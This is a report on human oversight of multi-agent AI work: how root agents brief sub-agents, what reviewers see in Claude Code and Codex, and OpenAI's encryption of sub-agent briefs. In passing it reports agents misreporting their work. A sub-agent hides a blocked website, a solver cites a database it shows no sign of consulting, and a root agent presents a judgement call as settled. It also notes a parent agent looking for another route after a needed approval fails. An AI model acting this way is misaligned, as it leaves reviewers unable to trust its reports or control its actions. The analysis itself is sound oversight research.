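# Human review of multi-agent AI work when the reviewer sees the result but not the delegation

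## How an agent delegates work and what record it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, plans a step, carries it out (a web search, a command, an edit to a file), reads the result, and plans the next step until it has something to deliver. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers now also let an agent delegate parts of a task to other agents. The first agent receives the person's request, writes instructions for the others, and turns their reports into an answer. The reviewer, who has to check that answer, usually sees little else. How well the reviewer can judge it depends on what the agents left out as they worked and on what record of the work survives.

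### Agents and sub-agents

The model itself only produces text. Software around it, often called a harness, passes it the request, carries out the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes Anthropic's agent Claude Code in these terms, as a model in a loop with access to files, a command line, a browser and outside services. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, a paper on agents for long web research, write the loop down as a sequence:

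$$q \;\rightarrow\; [\tau_0 \rightarrow a_0 \rightarrow o_0] \;\rightarrow\; [\tau_1 \rightarrow a_1 \rightarrow o_1] \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; y$$

Here $q$ is the person's question, $\tau$ a piece of the model's reasoning, $a$ an action such as a search, $o$ the resulting observation, and $y$ the answer. At every step the model works from the sequence so far, called its context, which has a maximum size.

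The limit on context size is one reason to split work among agents. Test logs and half-useful web pages pile up in the context and bury the requirements the person gave at the start. OpenAI's *Multi-agents*, a documentation page for the programming agent Codex, calls this burying "context pollution" and the drop in performance as a conversation fills up "context rot". A sub-agent, which another agent starts for part of a task, does the messy work in its own context and sends back a summary. In SearchSwarm, the agent that holds the person's question has room for 128,000 tokens (word pieces), and each sub-agent has its own room for 64,000.

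The other reason is speed, since three searches can run at the same time. In a 2025 account of its own research system, Anthropic found that splitting works well for tasks with a lot of parallel work or more information than one context can hold, and badly when all agents need the same context or depend on each other's results. It considered most coding a poor fit. OpenAI now recommends sub-agents for exploring large codebases and writing independent components, but still advises using a single agent when each step depends on the one before.

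Splitting work among agents does not reliably improve answers. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent set-ups with a single agent on 3,302 tasks, running the tasks three times. One set-up got 79.7% correct, against 76.7% for the single agent, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent. All of them used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current systems would rank. Delegation has still grown in scale. According to Soldani, Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run.

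### One delegation, step by step

In an invented example, a purchasing manager asks an agent to recommend one of three suppliers, A, B or C, for a two-year contract, and adds that the supplier must hold a current safety certificate. The agent that receives this request is the root agent. It starts three sub-agents as researchers, one per supplier, and then a fourth as a checker to review their findings.

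The root agent first writes a brief describing each researcher's task. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's list of what a brief needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Lan and colleagues go further, instructing the root agent in their harness to write as if to a new collaborator and explain why the sub-task matters, what the agents have established so far, what is still uncertain, and which leads have failed. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without a delegation tool, 50.0 with a bare one, and 57.7 with the tool plus the full instructions. Those instructions also cover when to delegate and how to cite, so the whole gain can't be attributed to briefing.

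Information is first lost when one agent delegates work to another. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested how well models build AI agents, using a root agent and a coding sub-agent that sees only what the root agent writes in each call. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the root agent had a detail that the code needed but never passed it on. The true rate is higher, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code counted as the sub-agent's error. The losses clustered in the compliance-review tasks, where affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

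Models also send material to the wrong sub-agents. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) had 27 models write the prompts for teams of sub-agents. The models gave each of two similar handoff instructions to a role that should not have had it about a quarter of the time (23.7% and 26.6%). They also left out background that a role needed. Such an omission is hard to spot because the sub-agent still receives what the paper calls a "clean-looking prompt".

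A handoff can also mention a condition without presenting it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a run in which one agent correctly flags a missing approval, the handoff text calls the approval a formality, and the next agent requests the forbidden send action. In the supplier case, "must hold a current safety certificate" could reach the researcher for B as "note any certification". This can happen without an attacker. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) points to several studies from 2026 in which constraints were lost when work was split among agents, even though everyone acted in good faith.

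**Starting the sub-agent.** In SearchSwarm, delegation is simply another action, $a_t = \text{call\_sub\_agent}(b)$, where $b$ is the brief. It sets off a separate sequence:

$$b \;\rightarrow\; [\tau'_0 \rightarrow a'_0 \rightarrow o'_0] \;\rightarrow\; [\tau'_1 \rightarrow a'_1 \rightarrow o'_1] \;\rightarrow\; \cdots \;\rightarrow\; r$$

The sub-agent prompt consists of standing instructions, which are the same for every task, and the brief $b$, which takes the place of the person's question. The sub-agent has no access to the root agent's history, so if the purchasing manager mentioned the certificate but the brief does not, the sub-agent works without that requirement.

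The research sub-agent then searches and reads, but it may not read the original web pages, because SearchSwarm's tool for opening them returns summaries. When a sub-agent's context is full, the software makes it write its report immediately, whether or not it has finished. On BrowseComp, a noticeable number of sub-agents reached the limit of 50 turns.

**Reporting back.** The sub-agent condenses up to fifty rounds of searching and reading into a report $r$, which the root agent receives as a single observation, $o_t = r$. The root agent cannot watch the work itself, so it learns of a dead end only if the sub-agent reports it. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a root agent asks for GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The sub-agent cannot open the page because the site blocks automated readers, but it does not report this, and the root agent sends further requests that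 fail for the same reason. Instructing sub-agents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

Lan and colleagues try to make up for the missing view of a sub-agent's work by requiring every important claim in a report to link to its source. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, opening pages made up 26.4% of the root agent's tool calls and searching only 11.1%, which they attribute to the root agent checking cited pages. These checks are a decent safeguard against misread sources, but they don't help with sources the sub-agent never looked for.

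The root agent combines the sub-agents' reports into its answer, and it can lose a correct finding at this point too. *Lost in Delegation* quotes a root agent that rejects a sub-agent's correct publication date for a novel, 2016, because it "thinks" the year was 2022. Fu and colleagues studied a related loss in ChatEval, a set-up in which three agents with different roles discuss a problem and another extracts the result. Across 371 school-level maths problems, the first agent's answer went from right to wrong by the end 36 times and from wrong to right 6 times. In one problem about counting fruit, the first and last recorded answers in the discussion were both the correct 12, but the final output was 10.

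Lan and colleagues print one research run at length. The task was to identify an Australian motorway whose "lead construction consortium" had earlier built the first section of a national rail upgrade. Three sub-agents all propose the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The root agent then finds that two different consortia built the motorway and the railway, with one company, Fulton Hogan, in both. Its reasoning includes the possibility that the question uses "consortium" loosely. It next briefs a sub-agent to check whether Fulton Hogan was the lead company in each. The brief contains neither the original question nor the doubt about the wording, although the paper presents it as an example of comprehensive briefing. The sub-agent reports that Fulton Hogan led both. The final explanation, which is meant to show "how every constraint is satisfied", names the two consortia and counts the consortium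 constraint as met.

The answer was correct, and the root agent probably read the question correctly. But that reading was a judgement call, and the explanation presented it to the person as settled fact, with no hint that the agent had hesitated.

### OpenAI's version

SearchSwarm is a research system with a single level of delegation. OpenAI offers a more open-ended design to developers, described in its multi-agent documentation as of November 2026. The feature is in beta. A developer switches it on in a request to the company's programming interface, and from then on the model decides for itself when to start sub-agents. It has six actions for this:

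- `spawn_agent` creates a sub-agent and gives it its first task.
- `send_message` leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn.
- `followup_task` gives an existing sub-agent more work.
- `wait_agent` waits for news from other agents.
- `interrupt_agent` stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context.
- `list_agents` returns the tree of agents, with the status and latest task message of each.

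An agent's name shows which agents it descends from. The root agent is `/root`, and `/root/reviewer/tester` is a sub-agent that `/root/reviewer` started. By default, up to three sub-agents can be active at once across the whole tree, but the documentation sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or on the total number of sub-agents in a run. Every agent has the same tools. If the purchasing manager's company has given its agent a tool for placing orders, the researcher reading B's price list has that tool too.

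Unlike SearchSwarm, OpenAI lets the root agent choose how much of its own conversation to pass on, with a setting called `fork_turns`. A sub-agent that receives the full conversation will get the certificate requirement even if the brief leaves it out, but it will also get the conclusions the root agent has already reached. Soldani warns about this in Claude Code, where a sub-agent can inherit the conversation it is supposed to audit independently. For example, a sub-agent that has just read the root agent's growing preference for supplier B provides little independent check on that choice.

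Information can also be lost when sub-agents report back. A sub-agent's final message goes to its parent, which need not be the root agent. If the researcher for A starts a helper to read A's accounts, the helper and the researcher each condense the findings before the root agent sees any of them. OpenAI's software also automatically shortens an agent's context when it grows long, so an agent can lose earlier material even without delegating.

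### What the run leaves behind

By the end, the supplier run has produced a good deal of text, and people wrote very little of it.

| Text | Author | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions for the root agent | AI vendor and the company's developers | Root agent |
| Request for a recommendation | Purchasing manager | Root agent |
| Root agent's reasoning and plans | Root agent | Root agent |
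| Standing instructions for sub-agents | AI vendor and the company's developers | Researchers and checker |
| Three research briefs | Root agent | One researcher each |
| Researchers' reasoning | Each researcher | The same researcher |
| Researchers' tool calls | Each researcher | The software that runs the tools |
| Tool results, such as price lists and web pages | Suppliers and other outside sources, sometimes via a summarising model | The researcher that asked |
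| Three research reports | Each researcher | Root agent |
| Brief for the checker | Root agent | Checker |
| Checker's reasoning, tool calls and results | Checker and its tools | Checker |
| Checker's report | Checker | Root agent |
| Recommendation | Root agent | Purchasing manager |

The run is everything from the request to the recommendation, which is the final output. The trace is the step-by-step record of the run, and it contains every agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The delegation structure is smaller and fits on a single page. It shows that the root agent started four sub-agents, what brief, tools and permissions each one had, and what report each one returned. Of the texts in the table, the purchasing manager, who is also the reviewer, wrote only the request and can count on seeing only one other, the recommendation. The four briefs and four reports passed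 between models.

Fu and colleagues recorded a run in which a lead agent in Claude Code, running on GPT-4.1, started a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer to answer benchmark questions. The solver's brief was to "solve based strictly on the question and associated context". The verifier's was to check the format and "assess answer validity as best as possible". The writer's was to "write ONLY the answer" in an output file and put the reasoning in a separate log. The traces do not show whether the model composed these briefs or took them from a template. One question asked how many nonindigenous crocodiles a federal database recorded in Florida from 2000 through 2020. The solver answered 11 and attributed the figure to the database, and the verifier found the format valid and passed the answer on. The output file contains only the number 11, which is correct. The published excerpt of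 the trace shows no step in which the solver consulted the database, and a reviewer could not discover that from the output file.

A trace can also be incomplete. For five of the set-ups that Fu and colleagues tested, the logs from one benchmark lack consistent task identifiers, so a reader cannot reliably match a logged search to its question. In another case, the discussing agents correctly answered "Finance" to a question about a type of merchant, but the final output was "clothing". The run had not kept the text of the agent that combined their answers, so Fu and colleagues could not tell whether that agent had changed the answer or the software had garbled it afterwards. A purchasing manager who received a recommendation for A when all three researchers favoured B would need the same kind of text.

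## What a reviewer is shown

Even when the software keeps a full trace, the reviewer never sees most of it. People see an agent's work in chat replies, code changes, permission prompts, live views of the run, and logs afterwards. What each of these shows depends on the product, and vendors change it often. In April 2026, OpenAI showed the activity of Codex's sub-agents only in the command-line version, but by June it also showed it in the desktop app.

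### Chat replies and code changes

The chat reply shows the least. When Codex runs several sub-agents, it waits for all of them and then returns one consolidated response, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page from June 2026. Claude Code adds one line to the conversation for each delegation, with the sub-agent's name and a short task description. Anthropic's equivalent page, *Create custom subagents*, gives the example `code-improver(Suggest code improvements)`. The root agent writes the brief even when the person picks the sub-agent by name.

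In the supplier example, the purchasing manager might see `researcher(Assess supplier B)`. From that, they can tell that a researcher looked at B, but not whether the brief mentioned the safety certificate.

Warnings can also reach the root agent without reaching the reviewer. Claude Code adds a note when a server error cuts a sub-agent off mid-task, marks a report as partial when the sub-agent has hit its turn limit, and adds a line when the sub-agent had to switch to another model. The root agent receives these warnings with the report. If the researcher for C stopped halfway, the manager may find out only if the root agent mentions it.

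With programming agents, the closing message often matters less than the code, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out. In its example, the agent closes by telling the user only that it has added the file they asked for. Reviewers read the code as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, often inside a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into a shared codebase). The diff contains every changed line, no matter which agent wrote it, but not the approaches the agents tried and dropped or the instructions they were following.

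The person who reviews a pull request is often not the person who ran the agent. Claude Code keeps its sub-agent transcripts in the user's home folder on the machine where it ran, so a colleague reviewing the change from another computer would need someone to send them the files.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt covers one action at a time. Claude Code normally runs sub-agents in the background. When one needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the sub-agent's name on it. The person can approve the action, or press escape to refuse it without stopping the sub-agent. Codex labels the request with the thread it came from, and the person can press "o" to open that thread before deciding.

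That shortcut is well designed because it offers the sub-agent's work when the reviewer has a reason to look at it. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, the session history has contained an unreadable string in place of the brief since early June 2026.

Some actions never produce an approval prompt. If the purchasing manager answers a background sub-agent's request in Claude Code with "allow this for the rest of the session", the permission applies to the whole session, including the root agent. In Codex, new sub-agents inherit the permission choices the person has made during the session, even if the sub-agent's own settings file is stricter. When Codex runs unattended, an action that needs fresh approval fails, and the error goes back to the parent agent, which may then look for another way to do the job.

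### Watching a run and reading it afterwards

While sub-agents are running, Claude Code lists them in a panel below the input box. If a sub-agent starts its own sub-agents, they appear under it in a tree, with a count of descendants beside each parent. The user can open any row, read that sub-agent's transcript as it grows, and send it a message. This panel is the closest the product comes to showing a reviewer the delegation structure.

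When a sub-agent finishes successfully, its row in the panel disappears at once, though the command `/tasks` will still open its transcript for the next 30 seconds. A failed sub-agent keeps its row for 30 seconds. A purchasing manager who comes back more than 30 seconds after the last sub-agent finishes will find a recommendation and an empty panel. In Codex, the command `/agent` switches between the threads of active agents, but as of June its code editor extension didn't show sub-agent activity.

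After that, the reviewer has to go to the files. Claude Code writes one transcript file per sub-agent and deletes it after 30 days by default. Each file has an ID instead of a task name, so the reviewer has to search for the one from the researcher for B. Companies can set up something better. Soldani describes an export through OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting software logs, in which every event includes the identifier of the prompt that led to it. An auditor can use this to reconstruct everything that followed from a single instruction if somebody switched on the export before the run.

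One experimental Codex feature gives reviewers each sub-agent's result directly. It takes a spreadsheet, starts a sub-agent for each row, and exports a file with every sub-agent's result, status and last error next to the original data. If the purchasing manager had the same four questions about each of two hundred suppliers, this file would be much better to review than a summary. The feature suits repetitive work whose results fit in columns, but it doesn't help much when the root agent splits up a task as it goes along.

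### The filter in OpenAI's sample code

Many people use agents through other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. Those companies decide what users see, and OpenAI gives them sample code to start from. The first example in OpenAI's multi-agent documentation is a function that reviews a pull request. It calls for three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests, and instructs the root agent to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings.

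OpenAI's servers send back a list of items produced by the different agents in the run. The function keeps an item only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its `type` is `message`
- its agent name is `/root`
- its `phase` is `final_answer`

The function then joins the text of the remaining items and returns it as a single string. The same filter appears in the TypeScript, Python, Go and Ruby versions. If the security agent reports a flaw and the root agent drops it while reconciling the findings, the caller gets a clean-looking review that shows no sign that a security agent took part or disagreed.

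A second example displays text while the agents are still writing it. Command-line programs have two output channels, standard output for results and standard error for diagnostics. The example sends the root agent's text to standard output and the sub-agents' text to standard error, with the agent's name in front. In the Python version, `render_to_user` handles the root agent's text and `log_subagent_text` handles the sub-agents' text. Somebody running the example in a terminal would normally see both, but a website that captures only standard output would pass on only the root agent's text.

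The same code saves the items from all the agents and sends them back to OpenAI with the next request, so the model gets a fuller history of the run than the user does.

A developer can delete the filter in a minute, but doing so reveals only part of the delegation. The agents' names are enough to rebuild the tree of agents. The developer's software also receives every call to the developer's own tools, since it has to carry them out. The sub-agents' text is readable and probably includes their reports, because a sub-agent's closing message goes to its parent. But the briefs and the messages between agents arrive encrypted, and OpenAI doesn't support reasoning summaries in this mode.

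Sample code is weak evidence about finished products because developers can and do change it. But OpenAI recommends starting from it, and a developer who never thinks about what to show will end up with a product that shows only the final answer.

| | Claude Code | Codex, June 2026 | Product built on OpenAI's sample code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| List of sub-agents | In a panel during the run; successful ones vanish when they finish | In the app and command line, not in the code-editor extension | Hidden from the user; the developer can rebuild it |
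| Brief | A short description; any more requires opening the transcript | Unreadable in the session history | Encrypted, even for the developer |
| Sub-agent's tool calls | In the transcript; prompts show those that need permission | In the sub-agent's thread; prompts show those that need permission | Hidden from the user; the developer receives calls to the developer's own tools |
| Sub-agent's raw report | In the transcript | In the sub-agent's thread, or the exported file for spreadsheet jobs | At most in a log |

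The root agent usually has only the sub-agent's report of what it did, as Anthropic confirms for Claude Code. If a reviewer asks the root agent for more detail, it can only repeat or embellish that report unless it first reads the transcript file.

### How often software waits for a person

The products above have a person nearby, but a lot of automation has no reviewer between the model's output and its effect. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, looked for human reviewers in automations built on n8n, a platform where users connect boxes on a screen. One box might read incoming email, the next have a language model draft a reply, and a third send it.

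Researchers collected 6,003 public n8n workflow templates that contain at least one language-model component, after removing duplicates and templates with no working logic. n8n stores each workflow as a file listing the boxes, their settings and the connections between them. In each file, the researchers started at every language-model box and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for a box that acts on the outside world, such as one that sends a message. They then checked what lay between the two boxes.

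A path counted as human-mediated only if it passed through an explicit approval step. Words like "review" or "confirm" weren't enough, because they often describe the task itself, as in a workflow that summarises product reviews.

| What lies between model and action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
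| A human approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language-model step | 372 | 6.20% |

The denominator of the headline 2.78% figure includes workflows that have no action to approve. Among the 4,268 workflows with a path to an action, 3.9% have a human approval step, which is still very low.

The count may overstate human approval because it includes any workflow with an approval step on at least one path. A workflow with one guarded path and five unguarded ones therefore counts as human-mediated. The count may also miss approval that happens outside n8n. One workflow that Tang and colleagues describe sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves the model's replies as drafts. A person still has to press send, but that happens in Gmail, so the n8n file contains no approval step.

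Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and found that their software had classified the paths correctly. This check supports their figures for the large groups better than their figure for the small human-approval group. If they drew the sample at random, about 194 of the 200 workflows would have come from outside that group. Finding no missed approval steps among 194 workflows is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, which is more than half the share they report for that group. The true share could plausibly be 4% of all workflows, but it is very unlikely to be 30%.

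A workflow file shows whether a connection exists and whether it includes an approval step, but not whether anyone ever ran the workflow, which branch the data took, what the model wrote, or whether the approver read anything before clicking. Public templates are often tutorials and demonstrations, and a company might add approval steps before using one for real work. The study is therefore good evidence about what people build and share, but poor evidence about how much human review happens in practice.

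One of the templates has an approval step that can still miss an obvious error. The template processes invoices that employees upload to the messaging service Slack. Software turns the invoice into text, a Claude model extracts the supplier and the amounts, and further steps look for duplicates and compare the result with a database. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. The checks look for malformed, inconsistent or duplicate data, but they don't fully compare the extracted amount with the original invoice. If the text conversion turns £1,800 into £1,300 and everything else looks normal, the wrong amount could enter the database without a person reviewing it.

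A person can open an n8n file before the run and see every step the software might take. No such file exists in advance for the agents in the supplier example, because the root agent decides for itself which agents to start and what to tell them.

### When the result is enough

Vendors deliberately limit what reviewers see, and they have good reasons. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives an uncluttered conversation as a reason to delegate research, and this helps the person reading the conversation as much as it helps the model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* describes a shift from working alongside one agent to supervising teams of them. This makes the reviewer something like a manager, who would have little time for other work if they read every draft and email their staff wrote.

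There is some evidence that watching agents is a poor use of time. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched their agents work to catch mistakes, and this often felt like wasted effort. Watching sometimes helped, as when one participant noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most participants found the traces illegible, and one regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

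Twelve interviews at one company are limited evidence, and they were about agents in general rather than sub-agents. Still, a trace from five agents working at once is unlikely to be easier to read than a trace from one.

Pu and colleagues then gave 16 people a side panel that picked out the decisions an agent was making during a run. Participants noticed choices their instructions had left open, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished work. They also reported a higher mental workload. Seeing more of a run therefore helps reviewers but takes more of their attention, and if a product showed everything by default, people would mostly learn to ignore it.

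The comparison with a manager is imperfect because managers don't rely on the final memo alone. They know from experience whose work needs checking, they usually gave out the assignment themselves, and they can ask how someone arrived at a number. The purchasing manager didn't write the brief for the researcher on B and has no experience of its work. Asking the researcher is sometimes possible, since Claude Code can resume many finished sub-agents with their full history. It can't resume Explore and Plan, the built-in sub-agents it uses for searching and planning research.

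Showing only the result works when the reviewer can check it without relying on the agents' account of how they got it. For example, anyone can check the count of 11 nonindigenous crocodiles from the earlier benchmark question against the federal database, regardless of which agent found it or how. Code can be checked in a similar way if it has a good set of tests that the agents didn't write. OpenAI suggests using sub-agents to write independent test suites, but a root agent that omits a requirement when briefing the programmer may well omit it when briefing the tester, and the code would then pass the tests without meeting the requirement. Soldani's rule is to trust observed evidence over an agent's closing statement, and a final output sometimes contains that evidence or makes it easy to get.

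The supplier recommendation is only partly like this. The manager can ring supplier A and ask for the safety certificate, which takes five minutes and settles the matter. But the recommendation might also include the claim that the agents found no complaints about A's deliveries. That sentence would read the same whether the researcher had searched twenty sources or had tried only one website and been blocked. The manager would have to repeat the search or look at the researcher's tool calls to find out which had happened.

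## Whether sub-agent instructions are kept and readable

Suppose the purchasing manager looks at the tool calls and finds that the researcher for B never searched for a safety certificate. Either the root agent left the certificate out of the brief, or the brief mentioned it and the researcher ignored it. The company would fix these faults in different places, and it needs the text of the brief to tell them apart.

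The instructions given to a sub-agent are useful only if somebody stored them, the company that deployed the agents can read them, and the record connects them to the output they shaped. Many records meet only some of these conditions. Fu and colleagues had logs of searches that they couldn't reliably match to questions. With the larger models in OpenAI's Codex, the log now shows which agent started which and where each set of instructions belongs, but only OpenAI can decrypt the instructions.

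Tracing a brief to the final output takes two links. The first, from the brief to the sub-agent and its report, is easy to record because software can give every agent and call an identifier. The second, from the report to a sentence in the final output, is harder to record because the root agent rewrites what it receives. For example, "B offers the best value" could rest on all three research reports, or on a preference the root agent formed before reading them. Identifiers don't show which, but a reviewer who has the briefs and reports can often work it out by reading them.

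### Session files, telemetry and the provider's logs

The first place to look for a sub-agent's instructions is the session file that the agent software saves on the user's machine. A developer can open the file in a text editor, but it is unreliable evidence because the user can edit or delete it.

Companies that want a central record export telemetry, a stream of events that the agent software sends to a server the company chooses. OpenAI does this, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), because ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but not why the agent did it. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections it allowed or blocked. When an alert goes off at OpenAI, an AI agent reads the Codex logs, including the original request, and passes its analysis to the security team.

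This is a good argument for keeping readable instructions, and OpenAI published it on 8 May 2026, four weeks before it encrypted the briefs Codex gives its sub-agents. OpenAI's list of exported events includes user prompts but doesn't mention briefs. Even if Codex treats a brief as the sub-agent's user prompt, software on the user's machine can't export readable text if it only receives that text encrypted.

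The provider has logs too. OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers Codex activity logs through its Compliance Platform. An employee can't easily tamper with logs on the provider's servers, and only the provider is certain to have handled the brief in readable form. But the customer sees only what the provider chooses to export, and OpenAI doesn't mention briefs in these logs either.

### Telemetry defaults

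Telemetry often leaves out the text of a brief even when nobody has encrypted it. OpenTelemetry, the logging standard that both Codex and Claude Code support, has conventions for generative AI that are still in development. They define separate fields for a model's standing instructions, the messages it receives, the messages it writes, and the arguments and results of its tool calls. All of these fields are opt-in. By default, software that follows the conventions records which model ran, for how long, how many tokens it used and which step it belonged to, but not the text.

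This rule applies to a brief twice, because the brief is a tool-call argument when the root agent writes it and an incoming message when the sub-agent receives it. With the default settings, the purchasing manager's company would get a tree of the supplier run that places all four sub-agents correctly but includes none of their instructions.

The conventions set this default because the text can contain personal or confidential data and there can be a lot of it. A company that opts in can put the text in the telemetry itself, or store it separately and put only a reference in the telemetry. The conventions recommend separate storage for systems in live use. This makes sense for briefs, because an engineer who wants to know why a run was slow doesn't need to read what the root agent wrote about a supplier.

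Someone has to decide before the run whether to log the prompt text. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex has a separate setting, `log_user_prompt = true`, that turns this logging on. If the purchasing manager's company learns after signing a bad contract that the logging was off, it can turn it on for future runs but can't recover the old text.

### How Codex came to encrypt its briefs

Until June 2026, Codex stored briefs in its session files as plain text that developers could read. *Codex Is Still Open Source*, a blog post that traces the later switch to encryption through the code, gives the example "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change called "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", after which the same field held encrypted text. The change applies to MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two delegation systems, and covers the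 three actions that carry instructions between agents: starting a sub-agent, sending it a message and giving it more work.

A brief now travels like this:

1. The root agent's model, running on OpenAI's servers, writes the brief.
2. OpenAI's servers encrypt it and send the ciphertext to Codex on the user's machine.
3. Codex saves the ciphertext in a field called `encrypted_content` and leaves the field for readable text empty.
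4. To start the sub-agent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI's servers decrypt it and give the readable brief to the model that acts as the sub-agent.

In Codex, OpenAI can read a sub-agent's encrypted brief at both ends, but the user can't read it at all. This differs from an encrypted messaging app, where the company carrying the messages can't read them. The code on the user's machine is open source, but it can't decrypt the brief. OpenAI's developers also removed the preview of encrypted tasks from the interface, so the omission is deliberate.

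A reviewer can still read the sub-agent's commands, their output, the code it changes and the result it returns, and can often infer the brief from them. If the researcher for B searched only for prices and delivery times, the brief probably asked for those. But this inference is weakest for omissions, which are also the hardest faults to spot in a brief.

Before it hid briefs, Codex already received the model's reasoning as ciphertext, along with the condensed history that OpenAI's servers produce when a conversation grows too long. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that briefs are different because reasoning helps one model reach an answer, while a brief directs another agent's work. If a sub-agent deletes the wrong file, for example, it may have been following the brief. This is a good distinction, and it also explains why people want to read a brief after something has gone wrong, even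 if they ignored it at the time.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about how much this matters. One found it odd to object over sub-agent prompts, since users already let agents act freely and don't read everything they do. Another said that when a run fails, he reads the session record to find which part of his prompt wasn't explicit enough, then tries again. He had planned to do the same with sub-agents until he ran into the encryption. Forum comments can't show how common this habit is, but his example shows that briefs can be useful even if nobody reads all of them.

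### Which models are affected

The older delegation system, MultiAgentV1, still stores readable briefs, but for a while Codex ignored the setting to switch back to it when running GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, OpenAI then appears to have returned GPT-5.5 to the readable system and made encryption compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, kept readable briefs.

Daniel Vaughan, who runs a blog about Codex, explains that Codex comes with a catalogue of models that specifies a delegation system for some of them and overrides the user's own settings. He points out in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* that companies are most likely to give complex delegated work to the models whose briefs they can't read. He also cites a complaint, in a bug report from 4 July, that the compulsory system hides documented settings for custom agents, including the one that limits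 a sub-agent's access to the machine.

Several developers also reported that some handoffs under the new system failed because the receiving side couldn't decrypt the brief, sometimes even when both agents ran on the same model. Some have stopped using sub-agents or moved to open-source alternatives, according to *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a report on the French developer site Developpez.com.

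Vaughan suggests several workarounds. A company can use Luna, which is somewhat less capable, or edit the model catalogue to force the older system, though this may stop working whenever OpenAI updates Codex. It can log the name of each delegated task, since task names aren't encrypted. It can also instruct the root agent to write a one-line summary of every brief to a file before delegating, but Vaughan warns that the model may not comply. Even if it does, its summary won't reliably show what it forgot to include in the brief.

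### What OpenAI's current documentation shows

OpenAI has since extended the design to newer models. Its API documentation now covers GPT-6.2 and includes an example of what a company's software receives when one agent starts another and gets a message back.

| Record | Readable | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a sub-agent | The action, the task name, the `fork_turns` setting and the name of the agent that made the call | The brief |
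| The result of that call | The new agent's path, such as `/root/agent_a` | Nothing |
| A message from one agent to another | Sender and recipient | The message |

The strong point of this record is that a shared identifier connects the call to its result. The `fork_turns` setting helps too, because it shows whether the researcher for B also received the conversation in which the manager mentioned the certificate.

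The reviewer can judge what the brief said only from the task name, which the root agent chooses. The name may give some idea of the job, as `check_supplier_b` does, or none, like `agent_a` in OpenAI's example. Messages from a sub-agent to its parent are also encrypted, so a developer who sees a sub-agent's closing text can't confirm that the parent received the same words.

The documentation lists Luna as supported, along with all the other GPT-5.6 models, and makes no exception for it. A developer who needs readable briefs can leave this feature off and write a delegation tool instead. The company's own software would then receive each brief as a normal tool call and pass it to a separate model request. This takes more work, and the developer has to manage the agents, but the company gets the text before the sub-agent starts.

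### The proposal for a readable copy

On 13 June, eight days after the change, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the record. He made the request in *Regression*, a bug report in Codex's public repository (ignatremizov, 2026). He proposed keeping the encrypted delivery and adding a second field, `task_message`, with the brief in readable form. Codex would save this copy in the local history and in its traces, and would refuse to start a sub-agent if the field was empty.

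Remizov also wrote a working version with three settings: encryption only, encryption with a readable copy, and plain text. Each communication can hold at most 8 KiB in total. If nothing else takes up the space, that is roughly 1,300 words of English, which is plenty for most briefs.

A weakness of the proposal for audits is that Codex can't check whether the readable copy matches the encrypted message. In Vaughan's description, the root agent's model supplies both. Codex can check that the copy isn't empty, but it can't decrypt the message to compare them. The model might write a detailed brief in the encrypted field and only a summary in the other, without any deception intended, because it treats the second field as a label. OpenAI could fix this by having its servers produce the copy from the same text they encrypt.

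Even an exact copy of the instructions would be incomplete when the sub-agent also receives part of the root agent's conversation. The reviewer could recover much of that part from the root agent's session file, but not the reasoning or any history that OpenAI's servers had already condensed.

On 27 July, Vaughan (2026) noted that the bug report had drawn 27 interactions but no official answer. He also relayed OpenAI's only known statement on the matter, made to the technology news site InfoWorld, that the protocol "remains under development".

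### Why OpenAI might want to hide them

OpenAI hasn't given a reason for the change of 5 June. In January, it had pointed readers to its public repository for more detail on how Codex works, but the change appeared there without an explanation. Outsiders have mostly suggested two reasons, protection against copying and privacy.

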